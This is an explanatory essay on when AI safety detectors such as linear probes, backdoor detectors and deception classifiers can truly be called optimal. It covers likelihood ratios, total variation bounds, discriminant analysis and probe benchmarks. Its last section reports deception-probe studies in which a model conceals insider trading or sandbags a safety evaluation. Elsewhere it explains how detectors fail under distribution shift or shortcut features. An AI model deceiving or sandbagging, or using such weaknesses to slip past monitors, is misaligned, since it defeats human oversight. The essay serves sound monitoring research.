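# The distributional assumptions behind optimality claims for AI safety detectors

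## What does it mean to call a detector optimal?

An AI safety detector is a rule that scores each case and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The case may be a message to a chatbot, an example in a training set, or a neural network's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes internally while processing an input. One kind of detector, the probe, is a small classifier trained on activations. Deception classifiers flag answers in which a model misleads its user. Backdoor detectors search for behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Anomaly scores measure how much a case differs from known harmless data, and developers fit them without harmful examples.

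Researchers sometimes call an AI safety detector optimal, or report that it separates harmful cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. Both claims depend on the distributions of the two kinds of case, meaning which observations each kind produces and how often. If harmful and harmless cases never produced the same observation, a perfect rule would exist. If both kinds produced each observation with the same probability, no rule could beat guessing. Most real detectors fall between these extremes, and the difficulty lies in the overlap region, the observations that both kinds produce with appreciable probability. Calling a rule optimal is a claim about how well it handles that region, so it requires some assumption about what the region contains.

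### One score and one threshold

Each threshold determines two rates. The true positive rate, which statisticians call power and machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

As a numerical example of the trade-off, suppose a detector's scores on harmless cases follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Its scores on harmful cases follow N(3,1), the same shape shifted three units to the right.

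| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | False alarms per million harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 66,800 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 91.2% | 50,000 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75.0% | 10,000 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46.4% | 1,000 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 23.6% | 100 |

The row an operator should choose depends partly on how rare harmful messages are. Suppose a service handles a million harmless messages a day and 100 harmful ones. With the threshold at 1.50, the detector catches 93 of the 100 harmful messages but also stops nearly 67,000 harmless ones. With the threshold at 2.33, it catches 75, and still fewer than 1% of the messages it stops are harmful.

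The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and a perfect detector gives a curve that runs up the left side and along the top. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, a random harmful score minus a random harmless score has mean 3 and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z.

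The detector has an AUROC of 0.983, close to the perfect score of 1, but it misses a quarter of the harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. This is possible because AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, most of which no operator would tolerate. The range below 1% makes up only a hundredth of the average. If the highest-scoring 1% of harmless cases were odd enough to outrank every harmful case, as security researchers' test messages might be, the detector would catch nothing at any false positive rate below 1%, but its AUROC would still be about 0.977.

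### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A cleverer rule might catch more than 75% from the same scores. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out when that is possible. They looked for rules that would keep people who follow them from being wrong too often in the long run, because they had given up hope that a test could reveal whether a particular hypothesis is true. Similarly, a safety alarm means only that a rule with known error rates has flagged a message, which may still be harmless.

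Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it specifies the probability of every possible observation, and composite if it covers many possible distributions. The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns two simple hypotheses. For a detector, these are that a case comes from one exact distribution of harmless cases, with density p₀, or from one exact distribution of harmful cases, with density p₁.

Holding down false positives is easy by itself. Any set of observations that harmless cases rarely produce will serve as an alarm region, and Neyman and Pearson sketched four quite different regions that could all share one false positive rate. Such regions differ in how much harm they catch. The lemma identifies the best of them: among all rules with a given false positive rate, the highest true positive rate belongs to the rule that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio

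p₁(x) / p₀(x)

exceeds a constant k, with k set to produce the false positive rate in question. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation x is under the harmful distribution, divided by how probable it is under the harmless one.

Adding an observation x to the alarm region raises the false positive rate by p₀(x) and the detection rate by p₁(x). The likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is therefore the gain in detection per unit of false positive rate. The way to catch the most harm within a fixed false positive rate is to add the observations with the highest ratios first and work downwards until the limit is reached.

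To prove this, let R be the region where the ratio exceeds k, and let S be any other region with the same false positive rate. The parts of R and S outside their overlap have the same probability c under the harmless distribution. The ratio exceeds k throughout R's part, so harmful cases land there with probability at least kc. S's part lies outside R, where the ratio is at most k, so harmful cases land there with probability at most kc. R therefore catches harmful cases at least as often as S.

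A test based on a sensible-looking statistic can miss noticeably more real changes than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false positive rate. One of Neyman and Pearson's examples uses five measurements from a Gaussian with a known mean to test whether its standard deviation has grown. The likelihood-ratio test uses the average squared distance from the known mean. Neyman and Pearson suspected that statisticians had often used the sample variance instead, which measures distance from the sample's own average. At a 1% false positive rate, the sample-variance test misses a doubling of the standard deviation 49% of the time, compared with 42% for the likelihood-ratio test. For a tripling, the figures are 17% and 11%.

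In the running example, the likelihood ratio is exp(3x − 4.5). It equals 1 at x = 1.5, halfway between the two means, and about 12 at x = 2.33. Because the ratio always increases with x, setting a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to setting one on the score. The 75% in the table is therefore the most that any rule using only these scores can catch at a 1% false positive rate.

A detector can be optimal without computing the likelihood ratio itself, as long as it ranks cases in the same order as the ratio does. In *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification*, Ngairangbam and Spannowsky (2026) state that a classifier is optimal at every false positive rate if and only if its score is a monotonic function of the likelihood ratio. A detector that uses the logarithm of the ratio, or twice the ratio, is therefore still optimal. They also point to the standard result that training a classifier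 with a suitable loss function, such as cross-entropy, approximates such a function, so a developer can build a good detector without writing down p₀ or p₁. However, the classifier approximates the ratio between the two collections of training examples, which may differ from the ratio between harmless and harmful cases in use.

The lemma requires that both distributions be known exactly and that every case come from one of them. Ngairangbam and Spannowsky use the word "exhaustive" for the second condition. The lemma does not cover kinds of attack that p₁ leaves out. It also does not determine which false positive rate to aim for. Neyman and Pearson left that choice to the investigator, since it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. They compared it to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner.

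### The ceiling set by total variation distance

When both kinds of mistake matter equally, a natural summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless cases that pass without an alarm. A little rearrangement gives

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (true positive rate − false positive rate)/2.

The best balanced accuracy a detector can achieve depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the harmful and harmless distributions. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of observations. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Krishnamurthy's course notes, *Lecture 21* (2017), derive the limit. The set of observations that trigger the detector's alarm has a probability equal to the true positive rate under the harmful distribution and the false positive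 rate under the harmless one, so the gap between the two rates can't exceed TV. Balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half that gap, so its best possible value is 1/2 + TV/2.

Rigollet and Hütter (2023) show in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that the likelihood-ratio test with k = 1 achieves the highest possible balanced accuracy. This test raises an alarm whenever the observation is at least as probable under the harmful distribution as under the harmless one. They also show that the sum of its two error rates equals the area where the two density curves overlap. For N(0,1) and N(3,1), the curves cross at 1.5, and each distribution has probability 0.067 on the wrong side of that point. The overlap is therefore 0.134, TV is 0.866, and the best balanced accuracy is 0.933.

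This ceiling depends only on the two distributions and applies to every rule that uses the same observations, so more training data or computing power cannot raise it, though changing the observations can. Reducing a long text or a vector of activations to a single score either lowers TV or leaves it unchanged. The limit of 0.933 therefore applies to rules that see only the score, and a rule that reads the whole input might do better.

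AUROC has a ceiling of its own. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, who were studying tools that try to tell machine-written text from human writing, proved that for any detector and any two distributions

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The best detector may not reach this upper limit. With TV at 0.866, the bound is 0.991, while the best AUROC in the running example is 0.983. The lemma also implies a lower limit for the best detector. The slope of its ROC curve at each point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold, which falls from left to right, so the curve is concave. The curve's greatest height above the diagonal is TV, and a concave curve that reaches that height has an area of at least 1/2 + TV/2 under it. A TV of 0.866 is therefore compatible with a best AUROC anywhere from 0.933 to 0.991, depending on how the distributions overlap.

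The same reasoning gives a quick check on detection targets. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of cases at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, the difference between the two rates. The TV in the running example is slightly lower, so no rule on its scores can meet the target. Even a TV of 0.89 may not be enough. Two Gaussians with unit standard deviation and a TV of exactly 0.89 allow a true positive rate of at most about 81% at that false positive rate. To reach 90%, the harmful mean in the running example would have to move from 3 to 3.61.

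The best achievable performance is hard to determine in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues say that estimating the true total variation distance between text distributions from a finite sample is extremely challenging, and they calculated it exactly only for toy sequences of three symbols. So for most safety detectors, nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from the decision rule and how much from overlap between the distributions.

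### Four claims that go by the name of optimality

In the strictest sense, the one used in the lemma, a detector is optimal for two known distributions if no rule using the same observations has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate. The threshold on the running example's scores is optimal in this sense because the example stipulates both distributions. An optimal detector can still perform poorly. If the harmful scores had a mean of 0.5 instead of 3, the same threshold of 2.33 would still be the best available at a 1% false positive rate, but it would catch only 3% of harmful cases.

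A detector may instead be best within a class of rules, such as all linear rules or all networks of a certain design. How useful this is depends on whether the class contains a rule that ranks cases by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a designer considers only rules that ignore the sign of the score and raise an alarm when its absolute value is large. For a 1% false positive rate, the best rule in that class has its threshold at 2.58. It catches 66% of harmful cases, compared with 75% for the unrestricted optimum, and more data will not close the gap.

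Ngairangbam and Spannowsky found a real case of this in particle physics, where researchers classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. A common network design treats all the particles in a jet as interchangeable, so it gives the same score to any two jets that differ only in which particle has which role. If the likelihood ratio differs between two such jets, the network cannot rank them correctly. In their experiments on jets from top quarks, the network performed better when they relaxed this symmetry and let it use information about the bottom quark, and the advantage grew as they narrowed the range of jet masses.

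Statisticians also call a rule optimal in the minimax sense. The designer chooses a set of distributions, finds each rule's worst performance over that set, and picks the rule whose worst performance is best. Krishnamurthy notes that the assumptions lie in the choice of set. If the harmful mean in the running example may lie anywhere from 2 to 4, the threshold at 2.33 guarantees a true positive rate of 37%, the figure for a mean of 2. If the set extends down to 0.5, the guarantee drops to 3%. Both figures are correct, but they assume different things about what harm can look like.

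Minimax optimality is also often claimed only up to a constant factor. Rigollet and Hütter define it this way for estimators, so an estimator with several times the smallest achievable error can still qualify. This definition suits the study of how fast errors shrink as data accumulate, but it is less suitable for alarms, where a factor of seven is the difference between stopping 1% of harmless messages and stopping 7%.

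Finally, researchers may report that a detector is nearly perfect on a benchmark, which is a measurement rather than a theorem. An AUROC of 0.99 means that the detector ranked the cases in the test set well. It gives no reason to think the detector is the best possible, and it carries over to other cases only if they resemble the test set. Small test sets add further uncertainty. A detector with a false positive rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms on 300 harmless cases, so seeing none does not rule out the rate in the third row of the table.

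A good benchmark result and a proof that the detector is optimal under Gaussian assumptions can support each other. However, the benchmark result does not show that the proof applies to chatbots, since many rules that are not optimal also score well.

### How an assumption becomes hidden

Researchers usually state their assumptions in a proof, but people often leave them out when they use the result. *Know When to Abstain: Optimal Selective Classification with Likelihood Ratios* (Heng and Soh, 2025) is unusually open about its assumptions, which makes it a good example for seeing how this happens. The paper studies when a classifier should decline to answer because its prediction is probably wrong. A safety detector has the same structure, with harmful cases in place of wrong predictions.

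One of Heng and Soh's scores compares an input's distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. Both distances are between features, the activations in the network's last layers. They prove that this score is optimal in the Neyman–Pearson sense if the features follow one Gaussian distribution when the prediction is correct and another when it is wrong. This is a parametric assumption, meaning that the data belong to a family of distributions that a few numbers describe. Heng and Soh cite earlier work to support it, but say that the assumptions in their theorems are meant to clarify the link with the Neyman–Pearson lemma and need not hold in practice.

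A proof that a score is optimal under certain conditions is a reasonable way to explain where the score came from. Once the score is in use, though, it can be called optimal only for data that meet those conditions. In Heng and Soh's experiments on image and language tasks, their methods consistently beat existing ones, which supports the more limited claim that their scores did better than the alternatives they tried.

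Heng and Soh's second score avoids the Gaussian assumption by using the distances from an input to its k-th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified examples and among the wrongly classified ones. The theorem requires the number of examples to grow without limit, and k to grow too, but more slowly. They acknowledge that these requirements may be hard to meet with a finite sample. The theorem covers only the distance to the k-th neighbour, but in practice they average over the k nearest neighbours because that works better. They argue that optimality should survive this change under standard assumptions, which people who reuse the code and call it optimal are unlikely to check.

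A scoring formula can also contain an unstated assumption. Heng and Soh's Gaussian score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a centre relative to the data's spread in each direction, as recorded in a covariance matrix. The formula gives each class of input its own centre but uses one covariance matrix for all the classes, so anyone who applies it assumes that the classes form clouds of the same size, shape and orientation. The formula still produces a score when they don't. Even a plain threshold involves an assumption, that harm lies on the high side of the score.

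The choice of test data is even harder to notice, because it doesn't appear in any proof or formula. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found that on R-Judge, a benchmark for judging whether AI agents have behaved safely, a classifier using only the length of each record reached an AUROC of 0.940. Its performance fell to chance once the attacks matched harmless records in length. Harmless test cases can also mislead. Suppose the developer in the running example measured N(0,1) on everyday conversations, but then deploys the detector among security professionals, whose harmless messages score one unit higher. The threshold at 2.33 still catches 75% of harmful cases, but the false positive rate rises from 1% to 9%. Raising the threshold to bring that rate back to 1% lowers the true positive rate to 37%.

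## When is a linear probe the best test of a model's activations?

The examples so far began with a score, but a language model's activations at one layer form a vector of several thousand numbers, which a probe has to reduce to a score before anyone can choose a threshold. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If x is the vector of activations and w the vector of weights, the score is wᵀx, and researchers call w the probe's direction.

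Linear probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed x. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes safeguards at the AI company Anthropic that combine linear probes with separate classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. But a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of activations, which doesn't capture whether two activations are high together or whether one is unusually far from its average in either direction. A linear probe is the best possible test only if such patterns add no information about harm beyond what the sum provides, which is true under one classical set of assumptions.

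### Linear discriminant analysis

Suppose that harmless cases follow a Gaussian distribution with mean vector μ₀ and harmful cases follow one with mean vector μ₁. Suppose also that both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each activation and how each pair of activations varies together. The density of each class is then a constant times exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), with that class's own mean as μ. The constant depends only on Σ, so it drops out of the likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of the ratio is

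−½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀).

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½(μ₁ + μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Only the first part depends on x, and it is a weighted sum of the activations. The likelihood ratio therefore rises with wᵀx, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on wᵀx is the best rule at every false positive rate. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis (LDA). With a single activation, a variance of 1 and means of 0 and 3, the formula gives 3x − 4.5, the exponent from the running example.

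The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to activations that vary little within each class. Suppose harm raises activation A by 2 on average and activation B by 1, and the two vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 for A and 0.5 for B. The difference of means gives A twice the weight of B. LDA divides each difference by the variance, which gives A a weight of 0.5 and B, the more reliable sign of harm, a weight of 4. The LDA score has an AUROC of 0.94 and catches 46% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.81 and 14% for the difference of means.

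The gap can be just as wide in real models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) recorded the activations of three language models on true and false answers to questions, and on positive and negative reviews. They compared directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a smaller λ corrects more for the covariance. On held-out examples from the same source as the training data, the difference of means had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89, while setting λ near the average variance per activation raised it to between 0.96 and 0.98. They did not test whether the two classes have the same covariance.

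### What each assumption does

The derivation assumes that both classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, that the designer knows the means and the covariance, and that these parameters stay the same in use.

If the covariances differ, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio keeps the term −½xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)x. The best boundary between the classes is then curved. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) uses this ratio, which Zhu and Khalili (2026) set out for probes on language models in *WAQS*.

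An extreme example needs only one activation, x. Suppose x follows N(0,1) in harmless cases and N(0,9) in harmful ones, so the means are equal but the standard deviations are 1 and 3. The likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless is ⅓exp(4x²/9), which grows as x moves away from zero in either direction. A linear probe can only rank cases by x or by −x. Either ranking has an AUROC of 0.5, because a random harmful value is as likely to lie above a random harmless one as below it. Ranking by |x| has an AUROC of 0.80, and raising an alarm when |x| exceeds 2.58 catches 39% of harmful cases with a false positive rate of 1%.

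Even with an AUROC of 0.5, x can detect some harmful cases here. Because the harmful distribution is wider, the rule x > 2.33 catches 22% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. But training a linear probe would not lead a developer to that rule. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) quotes a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues, which states that if the class means are equal, the best linear predictor under any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression, gives every case the same output.

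A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the activations lack information about harm. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI describes a method for erasing a concept from activations. The method uses each example's label to shift the two classes until their means are equal, after which no linear classifier can beat chance. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often identified the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Because the edit used the labels, it left traces of them that a nonlinear rule could find.

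When the variances are unequal, a one-sided threshold comes much closer to the best possible rule if the means are well separated. If harmful cases follow N(3,9) instead, the best one-sided threshold catches 58.9% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The best possible rule, which also flags very low values, catches 60.5% at the same rate.

The Gaussian assumption is sufficient but not necessary for a linear test to be optimal. If the features are independent yes-or-no facts about a case, the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term for each feature, so it is linear too. It is still linear if the features depend on one another, as long as the dependence is the same in both classes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) derives this condition for panels of AI judges that vote on an answer. In its model of pairwise dependence, a weighted vote is optimal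 exactly when the judges' votes depend on one another in the same way whichever answer is right. Otherwise, the optimal rule must include terms for pairs of votes.

Heavy tails can make a linear test perform poorly even when harm only shifts the activations upwards. Cauchy distributions are also bell-shaped, but they produce extreme values far more often than Gaussians do. If they replace the two Gaussians in the running example, with the centres still at 0 and 3, a very high value is almost as likely to come from a harmless case as from a harmful one. The linear score still has an AUROC of 0.81, but a one-sided threshold with a 1% false positive rate has to be about 32, which catches 1.1% of harmful cases. At the same false positive rate, the likelihood-ratio rule raises an alarm only for values between about 3.1 and 3.5, and it catches 10.8%.

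The designer also has to estimate the means and the covariance from examples. For a layer with 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than activations, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the LDA formula cannot be used. Sadeghi and Becker added λI because they had too few examples. The optimality proof does not cover the direction they obtained. Shrinking λ towards zero would not have recovered LDA either. It would have led to a direction along which the training examples of each class do not vary, because there were too few of them.

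A shortage of examples also makes the separability assumption look more plausible than it is. When a training set has no more examples than there are activations per example, some linear rule will almost always separate it perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only held-out examples can show whether the rule separates new data.

QDA needs still more data because it estimates a covariance matrix for each class. Balakrishnan's lecture slides, *Classification* (2018), describe choosing LDA over QDA as accepting more bias in return for less variance. In a simulation in the slides, LDA had the lower test error on small samples and QDA had the lower error on large ones. A linear probe can therefore be the better choice even when the true boundary is curved. *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis* (2026) adds that both methods are sensitive to individual outlying values.

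Many developers avoid estimating Σ by using logistic regression. As *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) explains, logistic regression still assumes that the log-odds are linear, as LDA does, but it fits the weights directly, without assuming that the classes are Gaussian. According to *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025), LDA can exploit the shared covariance when the Gaussian model is right, but logistic regression is more flexible when it is wrong.

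### Mass-mean probes

Marks and Tegmark wanted to find the direction along which a model represents truth, and they argued that logistic regression can miss it. Suppose the model also represents an unrelated feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts its direction away from the truth direction, because this reduces interference from the unrelated feature and improves classification.

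Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, θ = μ₁ − μ₀. The basic version scores a statement with activation x as θᵀx. For data like the training set, they use θᵀΣ⁻¹x, which tilts the decision boundary to account for interference. They note that this version is LDA.

A proof in the paper's appendix shows that the corrected direction matches the one logistic regression finds if the two classes are Gaussians with the same covariance Σ and the data are unlimited. The proof first rescales the activations by Σ^(−1/2), so that both classes have equal spread in every direction. The best direction then runs from one class mean to the other. In the original activations, this direction is Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the difference between the class means. With a finite training set the two methods can differ, and if a hyperplane separates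 the training examples perfectly, unregularised logistic regression moves towards the separator with the widest margin.

Marks and Tegmark dropped the correction when they tested a probe on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on. Σ describes how activations vary in the training data, and another dataset may contain different unrelated features, or the same ones in different amounts. In the example with activations A and B, suppose the standard deviation of B is 2 in new data instead of 0.5, and nothing else changes. The corrected score, which was optimal on the training distribution, still relies mainly on B, and its AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.67. The AUROC of the difference of means falls only from 0.81 to 0.79.

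Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements, such as which of two numbers is larger or which country a city is in, and tested them on other topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the language model LLaMA-2, uncorrected mass-mean probes generalised about as well as logistic regression, though they did worse in the 7-billion-parameter version. Probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models, whatever the training method. However, Marks and Tegmark built their main datasets to vary little in anything except truth. That leaves less interference for a covariance correction to remove, which may be why the difference of means looks so much better here than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment.

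The mass-mean direction had a clearer advantage when Marks and Tegmark used it to change the model's behaviour. They added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true. A score of 1 means the model labelled them true as confidently as it does true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying the same statements.

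### The difference-in-means theorem

EleutherAI offers a theoretical explanation for this advantage in a second blog post, which proves that the difference in means is the worst-case optimal direction for editing activations by adding a vector to them. People who know only the phrase "worst-case optimal" could easily mistake this for a result about detectors.

The theorem addresses the problem that a researcher's labels may not match the concept the model uses. Labels for truth, for instance, might reflect human misconceptions while the model relies on a related idea. The post assumes that a linear function βᵀx + α, with β unknown, reads the model's concept from the activations. It also assumes that this function predicts the labels at least slightly better than a constant guess, and calls any function that meets this condition admissible.

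The first step is to show that βᵀδ must be positive, where δ is the difference in means. If βᵀδ were zero or negative, the average output for positive examples would be no higher than for negative ones. For a convex loss, replacing the outputs within each class by their average cannot increase the loss, so the function could do no better than a constant. Conversely, any β with βᵀδ > 0 becomes admissible after suitable rescaling and adding a constant.

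An edit that adds a unit vector u to the activations changes the concept's value by uᵀβ. The researcher wants the u that maximises this change for the worst admissible β. The component of β along δ must be positive, but the component at right angles to δ can have any size and either sign. If u has any component at right angles to δ, some admissible β will therefore make the edit lower the concept's value. Only an edit along δ raises the value for every admissible β. For example, suppose δ points along the first axis and β is (1, −10). Adding a unit vector along δ raises the concept's value by 1, but adding one tilted 10 degrees towards the second axis lowers it by 0.75.

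The theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not its size, because an admissible β can be arbitrarily small. It also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly. The theorem provides no information about error rates, because it doesn't include the covariance within each class, which determines how well a detector separates the classes. According to the post, researchers have found difference-in-means probes unusually robust for detection on new data, but it leaves an explanation for future work.

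Sadeghi and Becker's results show that the best direction for detecting a concept can be much less effective for steering a model. For truthfulness, the direction that best detected true answers shifted the models' preference towards those answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did, when each edit was scaled to cause the same disturbance on unrelated text.

### How much nonlinear probes gain

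If linear probes discarded a lot of information, more flexible probes should clearly beat them. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of probe on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a safety filter. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) at one fixed threshold. On activations from layer 40 of Google's Gemma-3-27B, a linear probe scored 86.86, a bilinear probe, which uses products of pairs of activations, scored 87.82, and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) scored 88.20. The MLP scored 1.34 points higher than the linear probe with about 257 times as many parameters.

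That gain is close to the noise from the test set of about 1,700 prompts, which gives a proportion near 88% a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Comparing the probes on the same prompts does reduce the uncertainty about the difference. The choice of layer mattered almost as much as the probe. At layer 32 of the same model, the linear probe scored 88.03.

The results for four models, each at the layer that did best on validation data, show no consistent ranking among the simpler alternatives. The last column shows Oldfield and colleagues' own method, which uses products of up to five activations.

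| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

All of these differences are small compared with the drop in scores from validation data, which came from the same collection as the training data, to the separate test set. In Gemma the linear probe fell from 97.83 to 88.03 and the MLP from 98.31 to 88.49. In Qwen the MLP was 1.8 points ahead on validation data, but the lead disappeared on the test set. A more flexible probe did little to solve the larger problem that the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

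Other comparisons give similar results. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.915 for a linear probe and 0.925 for an MLP on a test of false answers. When Zhu and Khalili used probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, a linear probe was 92.9% accurate and quadratic probes were between 88.9% and 94.7% accurate. A quadratic probe becomes linear when its quadratic weights are zero, so a perfectly fitted one could never do worse than a linear probe on the distribution it learned from. The quadratic probes' accuracies below 92.9% must therefore come from imperfect training or from differences between the training and test prompts.

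A simple linear probe averages the activations from the words, or parts of words, in a text, whereas a nonlinear attention probe learns which ones to weight most heavily. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), attention probes did only slightly better than averaging probes on new kinds of conversation. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes did worse than linear probes with averaging on a representation designed to work across models, although the two were close on ordinary activations. The paper suggests that when harmful examples are rare, attention probes have little chance to learn which activations to weight. Developers still build more elaborate probes, such as the design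 for Google's models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which passes the activations through an MLP before applying attention.

A small gain is good evidence that one particular nonlinear probe found little that the linear probe had missed on that data. It doesn't show that either probe is close to the likelihood ratio, since both may have too little training data or use an uninformative layer. A small average gain can also hide large differences between the probes on some kinds of prompts. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on prompts about private individuals and on prompts involving social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, a separate dataset of user conversations, the polynomial probe caught 82% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones, while the linear probe caught 79% and wrongly flagged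 12.5%.

A small gain also doesn't show that the classes have equal covariances. With N(0,1) and N(3,9), one variance is nine times the other, but the best possible rule catches under two percentage points more than the linear one. A developer can check the assumption more directly by comparing the probe's AUROC with its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. If the scores in both classes are Gaussian with equal variances, the AUROC determines the whole ROC curve, and an AUROC of 0.95 implies a true positive rate of 50%. For N(0,1) and N(3,9), the AUROC of 0.83 would imply a true positive rate of 16%, but the actual rate is 59%.

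## Do deception classifiers detect deception or the contrast they were trained on?

To train a deception probe, researchers need labelled activations from a model that is deceiving someone. Natural examples are scarce, so researchers usually stage them by instructing a model to be honest in some conversations and dishonest in others, or by giving it a character with a reason to lie. They expect the direction that separates the two sets of activations to also separate honest from deceptive behaviour elsewhere.

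This expectation rests on the assumption that deception shifts the mean activation by the same vector δ in every setting, where a setting is a topic, a style and a kind of deception. The mean for honest responses, μ, may change from one setting to another, but the mean for deceptive responses is always μ + δ. If the covariance within each class is also the same everywhere and the activations are Gaussian, linear discriminant analysis gives one direction that is optimal in every setting. Using a single threshold everywhere also requires that a new setting not raise or lower the scores of honest responses.

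The assumption can fail because the staged examples differ in something besides deception, such as whether the model is obeying its instructions. Better examples would then produce a better probe. It can also fail because different kinds of deception shift the activations in different directions, so no single linear probe is the best test for all of them, however good the examples.

### Apollo Research's probes

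The best-known results come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two contrasts, one between instructions to be honest and instructions to be deceptive, and the other between honest and deceptive responses in simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

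The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the test scenarios, but the 1% false positive rate applies to chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary by the organisation behind the study, notes that the probe gives much lower scores to such chat and may partly detect text related to deception. If, for example, scores follow N(0,1) for ordinary chat, N(2,1) for honest responses in the test scenarios and N(5,1) for deceptive ones, the AUROC is 0.983. A threshold of 2.33 then flags over 99% of deceptive responses and only 1% of ordinary chat, but also 37% of the honest responses in the scenarios.

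The reported true positive rate may be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for calibrating the threshold. After they corrected it, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

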